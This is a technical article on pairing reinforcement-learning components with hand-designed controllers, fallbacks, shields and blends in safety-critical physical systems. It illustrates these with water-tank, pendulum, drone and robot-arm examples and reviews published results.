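# Combining reinforcement learning with hand-designed controllers and fallbacks in critical systems

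## What the learned part chooses and what predictability means

A controller is a rule, usually a computer program, that reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands back to it. Control engineers traditionally derive the rule from a mathematical model of the system and prove, before using it, that the system will stay within limits. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score better. The resulting rule can adapt to conditions its designers did not plan for. But it is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what it will do. This is a serious drawback where a mistake can injure people or wreck equipment.

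Engineers have therefore combined learned and hand-designed control. In one arrangement, they design a fixed, finite set of control rules by hand, and a trained component, the learned selector, only picks which rule acts next. The rules are called base controllers, and together they form the controller library. In another arrangement, a learned controller commands the physical system (the plant) directly, and a model-based fallback controller takes over when the plant may be heading into danger. In both, the aim is to adapt while keeping the plant's behaviour within bounds that engineers can state in advance.

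### A tank and two controllers

Consider a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 4 metres. A pump fills it and a town draws from it. Every half-hour a controller reads the level and sets the pump, the level responds, and the controller reads it again. This is a feedback loop. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write all such loops in one line:

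xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here xₖ is the state, the numbers that describe the plant at step k; uₖ is the controller's command; wₖ is the disturbance, meaning whatever else acts on the plant; and f is the plant's own way of responding. For the tank the state is just the level h, and the line becomes

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + uₖ + wₖ

The command uₖ is the change in level that a pump setting produces over half an hour when the town draws its average amount. The level falls 0.8 metres with the pump off and rises 0.8 metres at full power. Demand above or below the average causes the disturbance, which we assume never exceeds 0.2 metres in either direction.

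The library holds two base controllers, which both aim for a level of 2.5 metres using the formula uₖ = −K(hₖ − 2.5). The gentle one has K = 0.2 and the brisk one K = 0.5, so at 3.5 metres the gentle controller lowers the level by 0.2 metres and the brisk one by 0.5. The brisk controller recovers sooner but works the pump harder, so the better choice depends on the time of day, the price of electricity and the state of the pump. The learned selector chooses between the two controllers every half-hour but never sets the pump itself.

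### Learning by trial on a live plant

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as optimal control when the dynamics are unknown. The learner looks for a policy, a function that takes what has happened so far and returns the next action. After each action it receives a reward R(xₖ, uₖ), and it seeks the policy with the largest expected total reward. For the tank, the designers might subtract points for distance from 2.5 metres and for electricity use. Unlike a traditional designer, the learner does not know the dynamics f, so it has to find out what actions do by taking them.

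So the learner must sometimes explore, taking actions that look worse than the one it currently rates best. A common method is to pick a random action with a small probability ε and the apparently best action otherwise. When Schoellig and colleagues trained a policy this way to balance a pole on a moving cart, its performance fluctuated widely during training and at times got worse. In a simulator, this wastes only computing time. Recht writes that reinforcement learning usually has "endless access to a simulator", whereas in learning on the plant as it runs, "you get one go".

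A learned controller that explores on the live tank can break the limit in a single step. If the level is 1.7 metres and a random command switches the pump off while demand is high, half an hour later the level is 1.7 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.7 metres. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*. They simulated three connected tanks with a controller that explored to gather data for improving its model. The levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without protection, the third tank dipped to 44.8% while its target was 45.2%. They also tested a safety layer that adjusted commands to keep the levels in a set from which a safe command should, with high probability, always exist. With this layer, they recorded no violation in about 2,000 seconds of simulated operation.

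Even a dip of 0.2 percentage points can matter if a limit must hold at every time step. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes such limits from those that must hold only on average, and finds that process plants typically need the stricter kind both while the policy learns and afterward. Standard reinforcement learning guarantees neither kind, and in their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantee for learning without a model of the plant as "none intrinsic".

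The library limits what exploration can do. A selector that explores at 1.7 metres chooses at random between raising the level by 0.16 metres and by 0.4 metres. With the worst possible demand, the tank ends at 1.66 or 1.9 metres, and both are acceptable. This sort of restriction does not have to slow learning. In the cart-and-pole example, the learner reached high scores in fewer trials once Schoellig and colleagues added a filter that corrected unsafe actions.

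### Stability, invariance and regret

That the tank survives one random choice does not show that it survives a thousand. For that, control theory has some standard definitions.

A plant is stable around a target x̄ if starting near the target means staying near it:

‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ γ(‖x₀ − x̄‖) for every k

The function γ is zero at zero and grows with the initial distance. If the distance also shrinks to zero over time, the stability is asymptotic. When demand is average, the gentle controller cuts the tank level's distance from 2.5 metres by 20% every half-hour and the brisk one cuts it by 50%, so the level converges whichever of them acts.

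Few plants are simple enough for engineers to follow every path like this. They look instead for a Lyapunov function V, a number computed from the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step:

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) < 0 whenever xₖ ≠ x̄

For the tank, V = (h − 2.5)² works. Under average demand, the gentle controller reduces V to 64% of its previous value at each step, and the brisk controller reduces it to 25%. When demand varies, V does not always fall, because a level of exactly 2.5 metres can only move away from the target. The level then settles within 1 metre of the target if the gentle controller acts throughout, or within 0.4 metres if the brisk one does.

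Stability concerns where the plant ends up. Safety concerns every state on the way, and the idea that captures it is the invariant set, a set S that the plant never leaves once inside:

if xₖ is in S, then xₖ₊₁ is in S, for every disturbance the designers allow

The band from 1 to 4 metres is such a set. At its edge the level is 1.5 metres from the target. After one step the distance is at most 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.4 metres under the gentle controller and 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.95 metres under the brisk one. Neither controller can move the level out of the band in one step, so no sequence of the two can either. This calculation is a certificate, a proof that a safety property holds under stated assumptions. If demand could move the level by 0.4 metres instead of 0.2, the gentle controller's maximum distance would be 1.6 metres, which is outside the band, and the proof would fail.

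Control invariance is a weaker property with a similar name. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some permitted command keeps the plant inside the set. This establishes that a safe command exists, but not that the controller in charge will issue it.

Regret measures how well the selector chooses, which none of the above does. It is the extra loss the selector incurs compared with the best single member of the library, chosen in hindsight.

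Regret = Σₖ cₖ(selector) − minᵢ Σₖ cₖ(controller i)

Here cₖ is the cost at step k, and all the sums assume the same starting state and the same disturbances. Suppose the cost of each half-hour is the squared distance from 2.5 metres plus four times the square of uₖ, to account for the pump's work. Starting at 3.5 metres under average demand, the brisk controller alone has a total cost of 2.67 and the gentle one 3.22. A selector that uses the gentle controller for the first half-hour and the brisk one afterwards has a total cost of 2.87, so its regret is 0.20. The tank was never near its limits in these runs. Regret can also be negative, because a selector that switches at the right moments when conditions change may have a lower total cost than any one controller used alone.

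### Three senses of predictability

People who ask for predictability do not always want the same thing. A safety engineer may want containment, meaning that the plant stays within a specified set of states. An operator may want foresight, the ability to tell which controller will act next. Someone who approved last year's version may want consistency, meaning that the response to a given state does not change after retraining.

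The tank can have containment without the other forms of predictability. Suppose the selector is a neural network that reads the past day's levels and demand, and the level is now 2.9 metres. The network trained in March picks the brisk controller, which lowers the level by 0.2 metres. At the same level, the network retrained in June picks the gentle controller, which lowers it by 0.08 metres. An operator who sees only the level gauge could not have predicted the response in either month. The proof that the level stays between 1 and 4 metres still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the controller is chosen, even if by a coin toss.

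The reverse case is just as easy to build, for example with a rule that always leaves the pump off. This rule is completely predictable, and retraining won't change it, but under it the tank level falls from 2.5 metres to 0.9 within an hour.

How predictable the network is also depends on who is predicting it. An engineer with a copy of the network and the same sensor readings can calculate its next choice exactly, provided the network has stopped learning and makes no random choices. The operator can't predict it this way, because they don't have a copy of the network or enough time to do the calculation.

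In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) tested containment on a much harder plant, a simulated four-rotor aircraft with a library of 81 base controllers. They chose 100 starting states, some close to the edge of the certified set, and flew the aircraft from each under seven policies: one fixed controller, five selectors from separate training runs, and random switching. The aircraft stayed inside the set in all 700 flights. No selector is less predictable than random switching, so this is good evidence that containment does not depend on predicting the selector's choices. However, the simulator matched the designers' model. When they delayed the sensor readings by 100 milliseconds, which the proof does not cover, no policy kept the aircraft safe. The certificate also covers only the tracking errors that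 the designers included in the set, just as the tank's certificate covers the water level but not the temperature of the pump.

Containment still holds after retraining here because the designers let the learned part choose only among options that maintain it. *React to Surprises* (2025) similarly points out that a stability guarantee for learned controllers does not depend on the reward, the data or the training algorithm if it holds for every policy the training could produce.

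Consistency has no such protection, and the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is poor at it. *GzDRL* (2026) reports ten training runs on a simulated hovering task. Five runs shared a seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, and their learning curves coincided. The curves of the other five, which differed only in seed, spread widely. Retraining can therefore reproduce a result if engineers change nothing, but they usually retrain because something has changed. Learning curves record only scores, and policies may also differ in how they behave. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats qualitatively different behaviour from identical training conditions as a persistent and neglected problem. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some robot policies learned to turn a peg by dropping it above its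 hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to failure on hardware, where policies from other seeds did better.

These policies controlled the robot or aircraft directly. A selector's behaviour can vary less, since retraining can only exchange one certified controller for another. With the tank at 2.9 metres, the March and June versions lead to water levels that differ by 0.12 metres after one step. That difference may not affect safety, but it may still matter to whoever maintains the pump or has to explain to an inspector why last year's test results no longer describe the system.

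### Origins

The problem of choosing among ready-made procedures first came up for computer programs. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue technical report whose 1976 version became the standard reference, Rice (1975) asked how to pick the algorithm from a set that will do best on a given problem. In 1996, Morse set out a similar arrangement in control theory, called supervisory control, for plants that engineers know only roughly. *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, by Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, describes a supervisor that runs several candidate models of the plant side by side, adds up each model's prediction errors, and activates the controller that belongs to the model with the smallest total. To prevent rapid switching, the supervisor either waits a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time, or requires a rival model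 to win by a set margin. The designers must supply at least one satisfactory controller for every version of the plant they consider possible. The 1990s also produced the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller backs up a complex one, and Perkins and Barto later designed base controllers that a learner could use safely in any order. Morse's supervisor follows a written rule, so anyone who can see the running totals can tell which controller is due. In *Learning to Coordinate Controllers*, Huber and Grupen (1997) gave the supervisor's job to reinforcement learning. Their four-legged robot learned a turning gait by choosing among existing controllers, in a single trial and without a teacher, under safety constraints that the designers could impose before learning began.

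## Deciding how much control the learned part gets

Huber and Grupen's robot could only choose among existing controllers. Designers can also let a learned controller command the plant directly and restrain it with a fallback controller that takes over near danger, a shield that blocks unsafe commands, or a weighted average of each learned command and a model-based one.

### Four ways to handle a low tank

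In the water tank example, when the level is 1.7 metres, an unrestrained learned controller could let it fall below the lower limit by switching the pump off during high demand.

A learned selector cannot make this mistake, because both base controllers raise the level from there. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, used this arrangement to keep a simulated quadcopter hovering despite disturbances. Each action their learner can choose is a complete control rule that keeps the aircraft inside the safe set. In their later study with 81 controllers, Tsai and colleagues needed no safety filter during operation. However, a selector can only take actions that one of its base controllers would take. Filling the tank to 3.5 metres at night, when electricity is cheap, might save money, but both base controllers aim for 2.5.

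With a fallback, the learned controller sets the pump and a monitor reads the tank's level every half-hour. Between readings, pumping and the town's water use together can change the level by up to 1 metre. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback, here the brisk controller, whenever the level is below 2 metres or above 3. Under average demand, the brisk controller can bring the level from 1 metre back above 2 within an hour. Between 2 and 3 metres, the learned controller may run the pump in any way, including filling the tank when electricity is cheap.

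Some fallbacks limit total harm over time instead of enforcing a hard limit at every moment. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) switch to a conservative policy once the harm so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future harm reaches a set limit. They prove that, with high probability, the expected total harm stays within that limit throughout learning if the conservative policy is itself safe and the model's error estimates are sound. This method suits pump wear better than flooding, because the total can stay within its limit even if one half-hour is very bad.

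A shield checks the command as well as the level. At 1.7 metres it allows any command from −0.5 to 0.8, because these leave at least 1 metre of water even when demand is high. It changes "pump off", a command of −0.8, to −0.5. A monitor that also checked the next command could be just as permissive. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats fallbacks and shields as versions of one device, the safety filter, which consists of a monitor, a safe policy and a rule for intervening. In practice, a fallback usually keeps control for a while, whereas a shield corrects one command at a time.

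A blend averages the two commands:

u = β·u(model-based) + (1 − β)·u(learned), with β between 0 and 1

Suppose the brisk controller supplies the model-based command, 0.4, and the learned command is again −0.8. With β = 0.9, the blend is 0.28 and the level rises under average demand. With β = 0.5, the blend is −0.2, which is still safe. With β = 0.2, it is −0.56, and high demand lowers the level to 0.94 metres, which is unsafe. The blend is safe here only if β is at least 0.25.

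| Arrangement | Can the plant receive a command no engineer designed? | What can designers prove? | What must they model? | What can an operator know in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned selector over a library | No | The plant stays in the safe set whatever the order of choices, if every controller preserves that set | The plant under each base controller, with its disturbances | The short list of commands possible in each state |
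| Learned controller with a fallback | Yes, until the fallback takes over | The plant stays safe if the handover always comes inside the recoverable region | The plant under the fallback, and how far any learned command can move it between checks | When the fallback will act and what it will do |
| Shield | Yes, among the commands the shield allows | No allowed command leads to a violation, if the model covers the plant's behaviour | The effect of every command on safety, at least coarsely | Which commands the shield rules out |
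| Weighted blend | Yes, whenever β is below 1 | Nothing about safety in general; safety under extra conditions on β | The plant, for the model-based command; its recoverable region too, for a proof | The model-based command, and how much weight it has if the display shows β |

### Shielding before and after the choice

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the shield to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. One of its examples is also a tank. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. If it opens when the tank contains 95 litres, the level stays below 100 for two seconds but could reach 101 after three. A shield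 that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open, and it could not then be closed in time to prevent an overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues solve this by treating control as a game in which one player sets the valve and the other, representing the environment, picks how the water level responds. The designers write down the safety rules and a coarse model that covers every possible response. An algorithm finds every position from which the valve player can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that lead to such positions. For this tank, the game has 602 positions. The shield took less than a second to compute, and it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

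The shield provably prevents the learner from breaking the rules as long as the plant behaves as the model allows. It also provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some plant that fits the model could make that action dangerous. But if the plant ever does something the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

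A shield can act before the learner chooses, by supplying a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. The second method also works for a policy that has finished training. If it is used during training, the designers must decide what score the learner records for a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either a penalty or the score that the replacement earned. Neither guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

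In their own tank experiment, shielded learners reached the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. But replacing commands can also hinder learning, as Cao and colleagues explain. When the level of our tank is 1.7 metres, a shield turns both −0.6 and −0.8 into −0.5. The two commands then have the same result, so the learner gets no evidence that one was worse. Training methods that improve a policy by small adjustments then have no information about which way to adjust it.

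For commands on a continuous scale, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes shields that make the smallest correction satisfying a barrier condition, a rule that limits how fast the plant may approach the edge of its safe set. Other recent work covers plants where no action is entirely safe and the designers accept some probability of harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield for such a plant cannot always be both safe and minimally interfering. In the paper's example, the plant moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a bad one that is certain to cause harm, and the designers accept a 50% risk. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the states is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. The shield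 observes only the state that occurred. If it allows the bad action there, it must forbid it in the other state, so it blocks some acceptable policies. This conflict does not arise when the designers accept no risk, as with the water tank.

Earlier shields for such plants evaluated each action by the risk it added. Heck and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk, because small risks accumulate. For example, three successive risks of 10% give a total risk of 27.1%.

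The designers may not know the probabilities either. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated them from simulators of small games and a media-streaming task, using up to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. They built shields that meet the safety requirement for every set of probabilities consistent with the samples, at 95% confidence. These shields met the required safety level in tests, while shields based on a single best estimate often missed it when samples were few. With too few samples, though, the robust method could not produce a shield. No number of samples can prove that an unseen event is impossible, so the designers must also know which events can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that can. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents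 a method that keeps updating the shield as the learner gathers data. Safety then conflicts with exploration, because the learner can get some of the useful data only by taking actions the shield currently blocks.

### Blending by familiarity or by risk

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, proposed a blend called RL-AR, in which β depends on the state. Its model-based half, the safety regulariser, is a model-predictive controller, which at each step uses an estimated model to plan several steps ahead within the safety limits, then issues the plan's first command. A neural network called the focus module computes β. Before learning starts, the designers train this network to output nearly 1 in every state, so that the regulariser has almost full control. As experience accumulates, the algorithm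 moves β towards the value that the learner estimates will bring the largest return.

RL-AR is meant to rely on the regulariser in states it has explored little, but it does not count visits. States that the plant visits often appear often in the stored experience, so the algorithm revises β many times for those states. β tends to stay near 1 in states the plant rarely visits. However, β is only loosely related to the number of visits, because one network computes it for all states, and training on familiar states can change the network's output for unfamiliar ones.

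Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in four simulations: two of blood glucose control, one of a chemical reactor and one of a pole on a cart. They counted how many of the first 100 training episodes broke a safety limit and averaged the counts over five runs. RL-AR had no failures in any simulation. Soft actor-critic, a standard learner with no protection, averaged 19.0 failures on the simpler glucose task and 99.2 on the reactor. A method that adds a learned correction directly to the model-predictive controller's command averaged between 3.6 and 7.8 failures. After training, RL-AR outperformed the model-predictive controller and matched or beat soft actor-critic.

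But the model-predictive controller had no failures on its own either. The experiments therefore show that RL-AR preserved that controller's safety while improving on its performance, but they give no evidence that blending adds safety. Having no failures in 500 episodes per task is also modest evidence for a critical system. If episodes were independent, a method that failed in 0.6% of them would still complete 500 without a failure about one time in twenty.

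Failures appeared when the model was badly wrong. In the simpler glucose simulation, they began once two of the patient's parameters were at or below 37.5% of their estimated values. Tian and colleagues' theory bounds how far the blend's expected return can differ from the regulariser's, but it does not bound the probability of breaking a limit. The method is also meant to let β fall to 0 wherever the learned policy becomes optimal, so the regulariser no longer restrains the policy there. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) adopts RL-AR for the soft constraints in its framework.

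In *Multiplicative Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020) measured familiarity more directly, by training five policies for a wheeled robot and treating disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar state. They represented the learned and classical commands as probability distributions and multiplied them, so the result is closer to whichever command is more certain. In a cluttered office, a learned policy alone collided on both test routes. The fused controller completed them in 184 and 131 seconds, compared with 271 and 148 for the classical controller. A well-tuned conventional planner took 154 and 153 seconds, so fusion was faster than the planner on only the second route.

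More recent blends set the weights differently. Cao and colleagues give the safe command more weight as the safety margin shrinks, regardless of how familiar the state is. This also reduces random exploration near danger. When the two commands have equal weight, the variance of the exploration falls to a quarter. They trained the method in simulation and on a physical cart-and-pole. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) trains a performance policy and a safe policy separately, then computes the mixture at each step. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned correction to model-predictive commands and keeps it small at the start of training, when its outputs are still random.

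### Why two safe commands can make an unsafe one

For the water tank, a blend of two safe commands is always safe, because the safe commands form one unbroken range. Many plants lack this property. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post and must shift at least 0.8 metres to either side to clear it. The model-based controller shifts it 1 metre to the left and the learned controller 1 metre to the right. Either command is safe, but the blend shifts the robot 1 − 2β metres to the right, so the robot hits the post for every β between 0.1 and 0.9. If the controllers kept disagreeing while training moved β gradually from 1 to 0, β would pass through that range. None of the four tasks that Tian and colleagues used involves such a choice.

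*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes the same failure in machines that average a human operator's steering with their own, and illustrates it with thought experiments. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) contains the theorem behind them, that averaging is suboptimal when either side has several plausible routes. Averaging works well if the two preferred routes lie close together. Discarding unsafe inputs would not save the robot at the post, since both inputs are safe, so the check has to apply to the blended command.

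Multiplying the controllers' distributions does not help either. If one distribution is narrow and centred on going left, and the other is equally narrow and centred on going right, the product is centred on going straight ahead, with half the variance of either. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their method stalls in such cases and suggest reverting to the classical controller. Cao and colleagues' formula for the weight assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the two commands, but at the post the margin falls and then rises again.

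According to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), designers can prove a blend safe if the model-based controller's weight reaches 1 at the edge of its recoverable region. This controller then acts alone at the edge, so the plant cannot cross it. But the proof assumes continuous control, and the water tank's controller acts only every half-hour. A weight that reaches 1 only at the 1-metre limit may therefore come too late, and β must already be 0.25 at 1.7 metres. Hand-tuned weights can also make the plant oscillate near the edge when the two controllers oppose each other. Van Wijk and colleagues instead compute the smallest weight that meets the safety condition, which removed the oscillation in a simulation of a simple moving mass.

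### Conditions that favour each arrangement

A learned selector suits a plant when engineers already have several good controllers for it and the hard part is knowing when to use each one. Because the selector only chooses among these controllers, a reviewer can examine every control rule the plant will follow. A selector is a poor choice if much of the possible gain would come from behavior that none of the controllers produce, such as filling the tank at night.

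A fallback makes sense when useful behaviour is too varied for a library but engineers know at least one reliable way back to safety. The monitor must also be fast relative to changes in the plant. If it read the tank level every 15 minutes and the level could move only half as far between readings, the learned controller could stay in charge from 1.5 to 3.5 metres instead of 2 to 3.

Shields work best with hard limits and a small number of actions. Designers need to model only what affects safety. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, left their tank's energy use out of the model, and the learner discovered it by trial. But *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielding has seen limited use because it requires expertise in formal methods and building the models takes considerable work. Its tool, Tempest, is meant to reduce both.

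Blending is attractive when a model-based controller already performs acceptably and sudden handovers would disturb the plant or the training. If the safe commands don't form an unbroken range, the designers should pass the blended command through a shield before it reaches the plant.

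## Designing controllers that are safe in any order

Controllers that are each safe alone may be unsafe when a selector alternates between them, so a reviewer who examines each base controller separately can miss the danger. Suppose a drone must hover at a fixed point on a straight line. Its state is the position error e, in metres, and the velocity v, in metres per second. A soft controller sets the drone's acceleration to −e − 0.1v, and a stiff one sets it to −4e − 0.1v. Each acts like a spring with a little friction and, if used alone, brings the drone to rest at the target.

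The selector might use the soft controller whenever the drone is moving away from the target and the stiff one whenever it is coming back. A drone that leaves the target at 1 metre per second then travels 0.93 metres before the soft controller stops it, and the stiff controller pulls it back through the target at 1.78 metres per second. Each swing out and back multiplies the speed by the same factor, so after five swings it is about 18 metres per second.

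The water tank could not go wrong like this, because its state is a single number and both controllers pull that number towards the same target. For other plants, designers can impose a dwell time, which gives each controller time to settle the plant before another takes over. Alternatively, they can design every controller in the library to reduce the same number, computed from the state, so that the selector can switch at any time and in any order.

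### A countdown the selector cannot stop

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used such a number to design libraries of controllers, without assuming anything about how the selector chooses among them.

Let T be the set of target states, and let L be a function of the state that is positive everywhere outside T. Their main theorem is short:

Suppose there is a fixed Δ > 0 such that, from every state outside T, every available choice either takes the plant into T or lowers L by at least Δ. Then the plant reaches T within ⌈L(s₀)/Δ⌉ steps.

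Here s₀ is the starting state and the brackets mean rounding up. To prove it, let k = ⌈L(s₀)/Δ⌉ and suppose the plant takes k steps without reaching T. Every step lowered L by at least Δ, so

L(sₖ) ≤ L(s₀) − kΔ ≤ 0

But L is positive outside T, so the plant must be in T after all. This contradiction proves the theorem.

Without the fixed amount Δ, L could fall by 1, then by ½, then by ¼ and so on, and might never reach the target value. The theorem also limits where the plant goes on the way, since L never rises above its starting value before the plant reaches T. Huber and Grupen's robot had safety constraints that ruled out dangerous actions but no guarantee that it would complete its task, whereas Perkins and Barto's condition guarantees both safety and task completion.

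Their first example is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. They choose units in which its length, its mass and the strength of gravity are all 1. If θ is the angle from upright and u the motor's torque, the angular acceleration is

θ̈ = sin θ + u

The torque cannot exceed 0.225 in either direction, and holding the pendulum horizontal would take a torque of 1. The motor therefore cannot lift the pendulum directly and has to swing it back and forth, adding energy each time. The energy is

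E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇²

The energy E is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it stands upright and still. If the motor switches off when E is exactly 2, the pendulum swings up and slows to a stop at the top. Perkins and Barto therefore take E = 2 as the target and set L = 2 − E, which starts at 2.

Suppose every controller adds at least 0.1 to the energy each time it runs for one second. Then Δ = 0.1, and the pendulum has enough energy within 2/0.1 = 20 seconds, whichever controllers the selector picks.

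The true Δ for this pendulum is much smaller. Perkins and Barto prove that a positive Δ exists but do not calculate it. Starting from rest, their weaker controller adds only about 0.006 in the first second. Since Δ must hold in the worst state, the theorem cannot guarantee that the pendulum will gain enough energy in less than about 340 seconds. In the experiments, the selector with this guarantee took at most 35.2 seconds to complete the whole task. The theorem is useful because it guarantees that the plant will reach its goal, but designers have to measure how long that takes.

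To find controllers that always add energy, differentiate E and substitute the formula for θ̈:

Ė = −θ̇ sin θ + θ̇θ̈ = θ̇u

So energy rises whenever the motor pushes in the direction of motion. But if a controller always pushes this way, the pendulum could linger about 13 degrees from hanging, where full torque exactly balances gravity, and gain almost no energy. A similar balance point lies 13 degrees from upright. Perkins and Barto therefore halve the torque when the pendulum is moving slowly near either point. They use two versions of this rule as base controllers, one with the full torque of 0.225 and one with half of it.

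### Four libraries for one pendulum

Perkins and Barto then measured how the restriction affects performance by relaxing it in stages. In every stage, the agent chose a controller once per second and tried to bring the pendulum upright and nearly still as quickly as possible. For each library, they ran the training 25 times, with 20,000 practice trials per run. They followed each practice trial with a test without learning or exploration, and stopped any trial that lasted 900 seconds.

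| Library | Does every choice add energy? | First ten tests: share completed | First ten tests: mean time | Last 1,000 tests: mean time | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-adding: the full- and half-torque rules | Yes | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Mixed: the same two rules, plus constant torque in either direction | No | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | Stopped at 900 s |
| Constant torque in either direction | No | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Stopped at 900 s |
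| Constant torque in either direction, plus a balancing controller | No | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Stopped at 900 s |

Only the selector with the energy-adding library completed every practice and test trial. The early averages for the others are high largely because some tests ran for the full 900 seconds. By the end of training, all four selectors were faster than the full-torque rule alone, which took 24.83 seconds. In the long run, the restriction made the constrained selector 2.3 seconds, or 12%, slower than the least constrained one, but the constrained selector was nearly as good as the full-torque rule from the start.

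The mixed library contained the same two certified controllers, but 4% of its early tests failed because the selector did not have to use them. If it kept choosing constant torque in one direction, the pendulum settled into a repeating swing that never gained enough energy. Adding certified controllers to a library is therefore not enough, because every controller in it has to meet the condition.

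In practice trials, however, the mixed library's selector always succeeded, and a second theorem explains why. Suppose L never exceeds some value U, and each step has at least a probability r of lowering L by Δ or reaching the target, whatever happened before. A run of n = ⌈U/Δ⌉ successes is enough to reach the target, and the probability of such a run is at least rⁿ. The probability of failing in m successive blocks of n steps is then at most

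(1 − rⁿ)ᵐ

which shrinks to zero as m grows. During practice, the selector chose at random 10% of the time, and half the controllers in the mixed library always add energy. Each step therefore had at least a 5% chance of a certain gain. With r = 0.05, U = 2 and the assumed Δ of 0.1, n is 20 and rⁿ is about 10⁻²⁶. This guarantees that the pendulum will succeed eventually, but gives no useful deadline. The longest practice trial actually took 80.9 seconds. The guarantee also depended on the random choices, so it disappeared in the tests, when Perkins and Barto switched exploration off.

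The formula Ė = θ̇u also shows why the constrained selector takes longer. At a speed of 1, full torque adds energy at a rate of 0.225 per second, but at a speed of 0.1 it adds only 0.0225. The pendulum stops at the end of every swing, so it gains almost no energy there. It is better to push against the motion as the swing ends, which removes a little energy but turns the pendulum round sooner, so it spends more of its time moving fast. The constrained selector is not allowed to do this, because pushing against the motion raises L.

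It did find a partial substitute, which was to change to half torque at the right moments so that the pendulum turned round sooner than it would have under full torque. This is how it beat the full-torque rule, which adds energy about as fast as possible at each instant but not over the whole run. The selector with the balancing controller had the further advantage that it could keep pushing after the energy reached 2 and slow the pendulum near the top, whereas in the other experiments the motor switched off and the pendulum coasted.

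### A noisy pendulum and a robot arm

In another experiment, random disturbances kept shifting the pendulum's angle, and the task was to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of each 999-second trial as possible. Perkins and Barto gave one selector three controllers that behave identically outside this zone, adding energy when the pendulum has too little and braking when it has too much. Inside the zone, one pushes left, one pushes right and one does nothing. A second selector could choose only among constant left torque, constant right torque and no torque, so it had to learn to swing the pendulum up as well as balance it.

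In the first test, the pendulum spent an average of 468 seconds outside the zone with the designed controllers and 922 seconds with the constant torques. In the last 100 tests, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The restriction therefore did not measurably worsen long-run performance, probably because it applied only outside the zone. Inside, where the selector had to balance the pendulum, it could choose among the same three torques as the unrestricted selector.

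The best single controller in this experiment left the pendulum outside the zone for about 570 seconds. The trained selector's regret was therefore about −380 seconds per trial, a large gain from switching. The formal guarantee was weak, though, because with this kind of noise the pendulum eventually enters the zone under any controller, even one that does nothing.

Perkins and Barto also simulated a robot arm with three joints, for which they had only one controller that always lowered L. They wanted to include four others: a faster one, a gentler one and two that fold the arm so that it is easier to swing. To make these safe, they added a rule. The arm follows one of the other controllers only while L is at least 0.1 and that controller is lowering it at a rate of at least 0.1. Otherwise, the arm follows the controller that always lowers L. Designers can use the same rule whenever they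 have one controller that always makes progress and several useful ones that sometimes don't.

After training, the average cost of a movement, which combined distance from the target with motor effort, was 320 with the wrapped controllers, 284 with the same controllers unwrapped, and 434 with the trusted controller alone. Wrapping raised the final cost by 13%, or by 6% when the arm's movements were noisy. But in the worst single test, the cost was 2,412 with wrapping and 244,510 without it.

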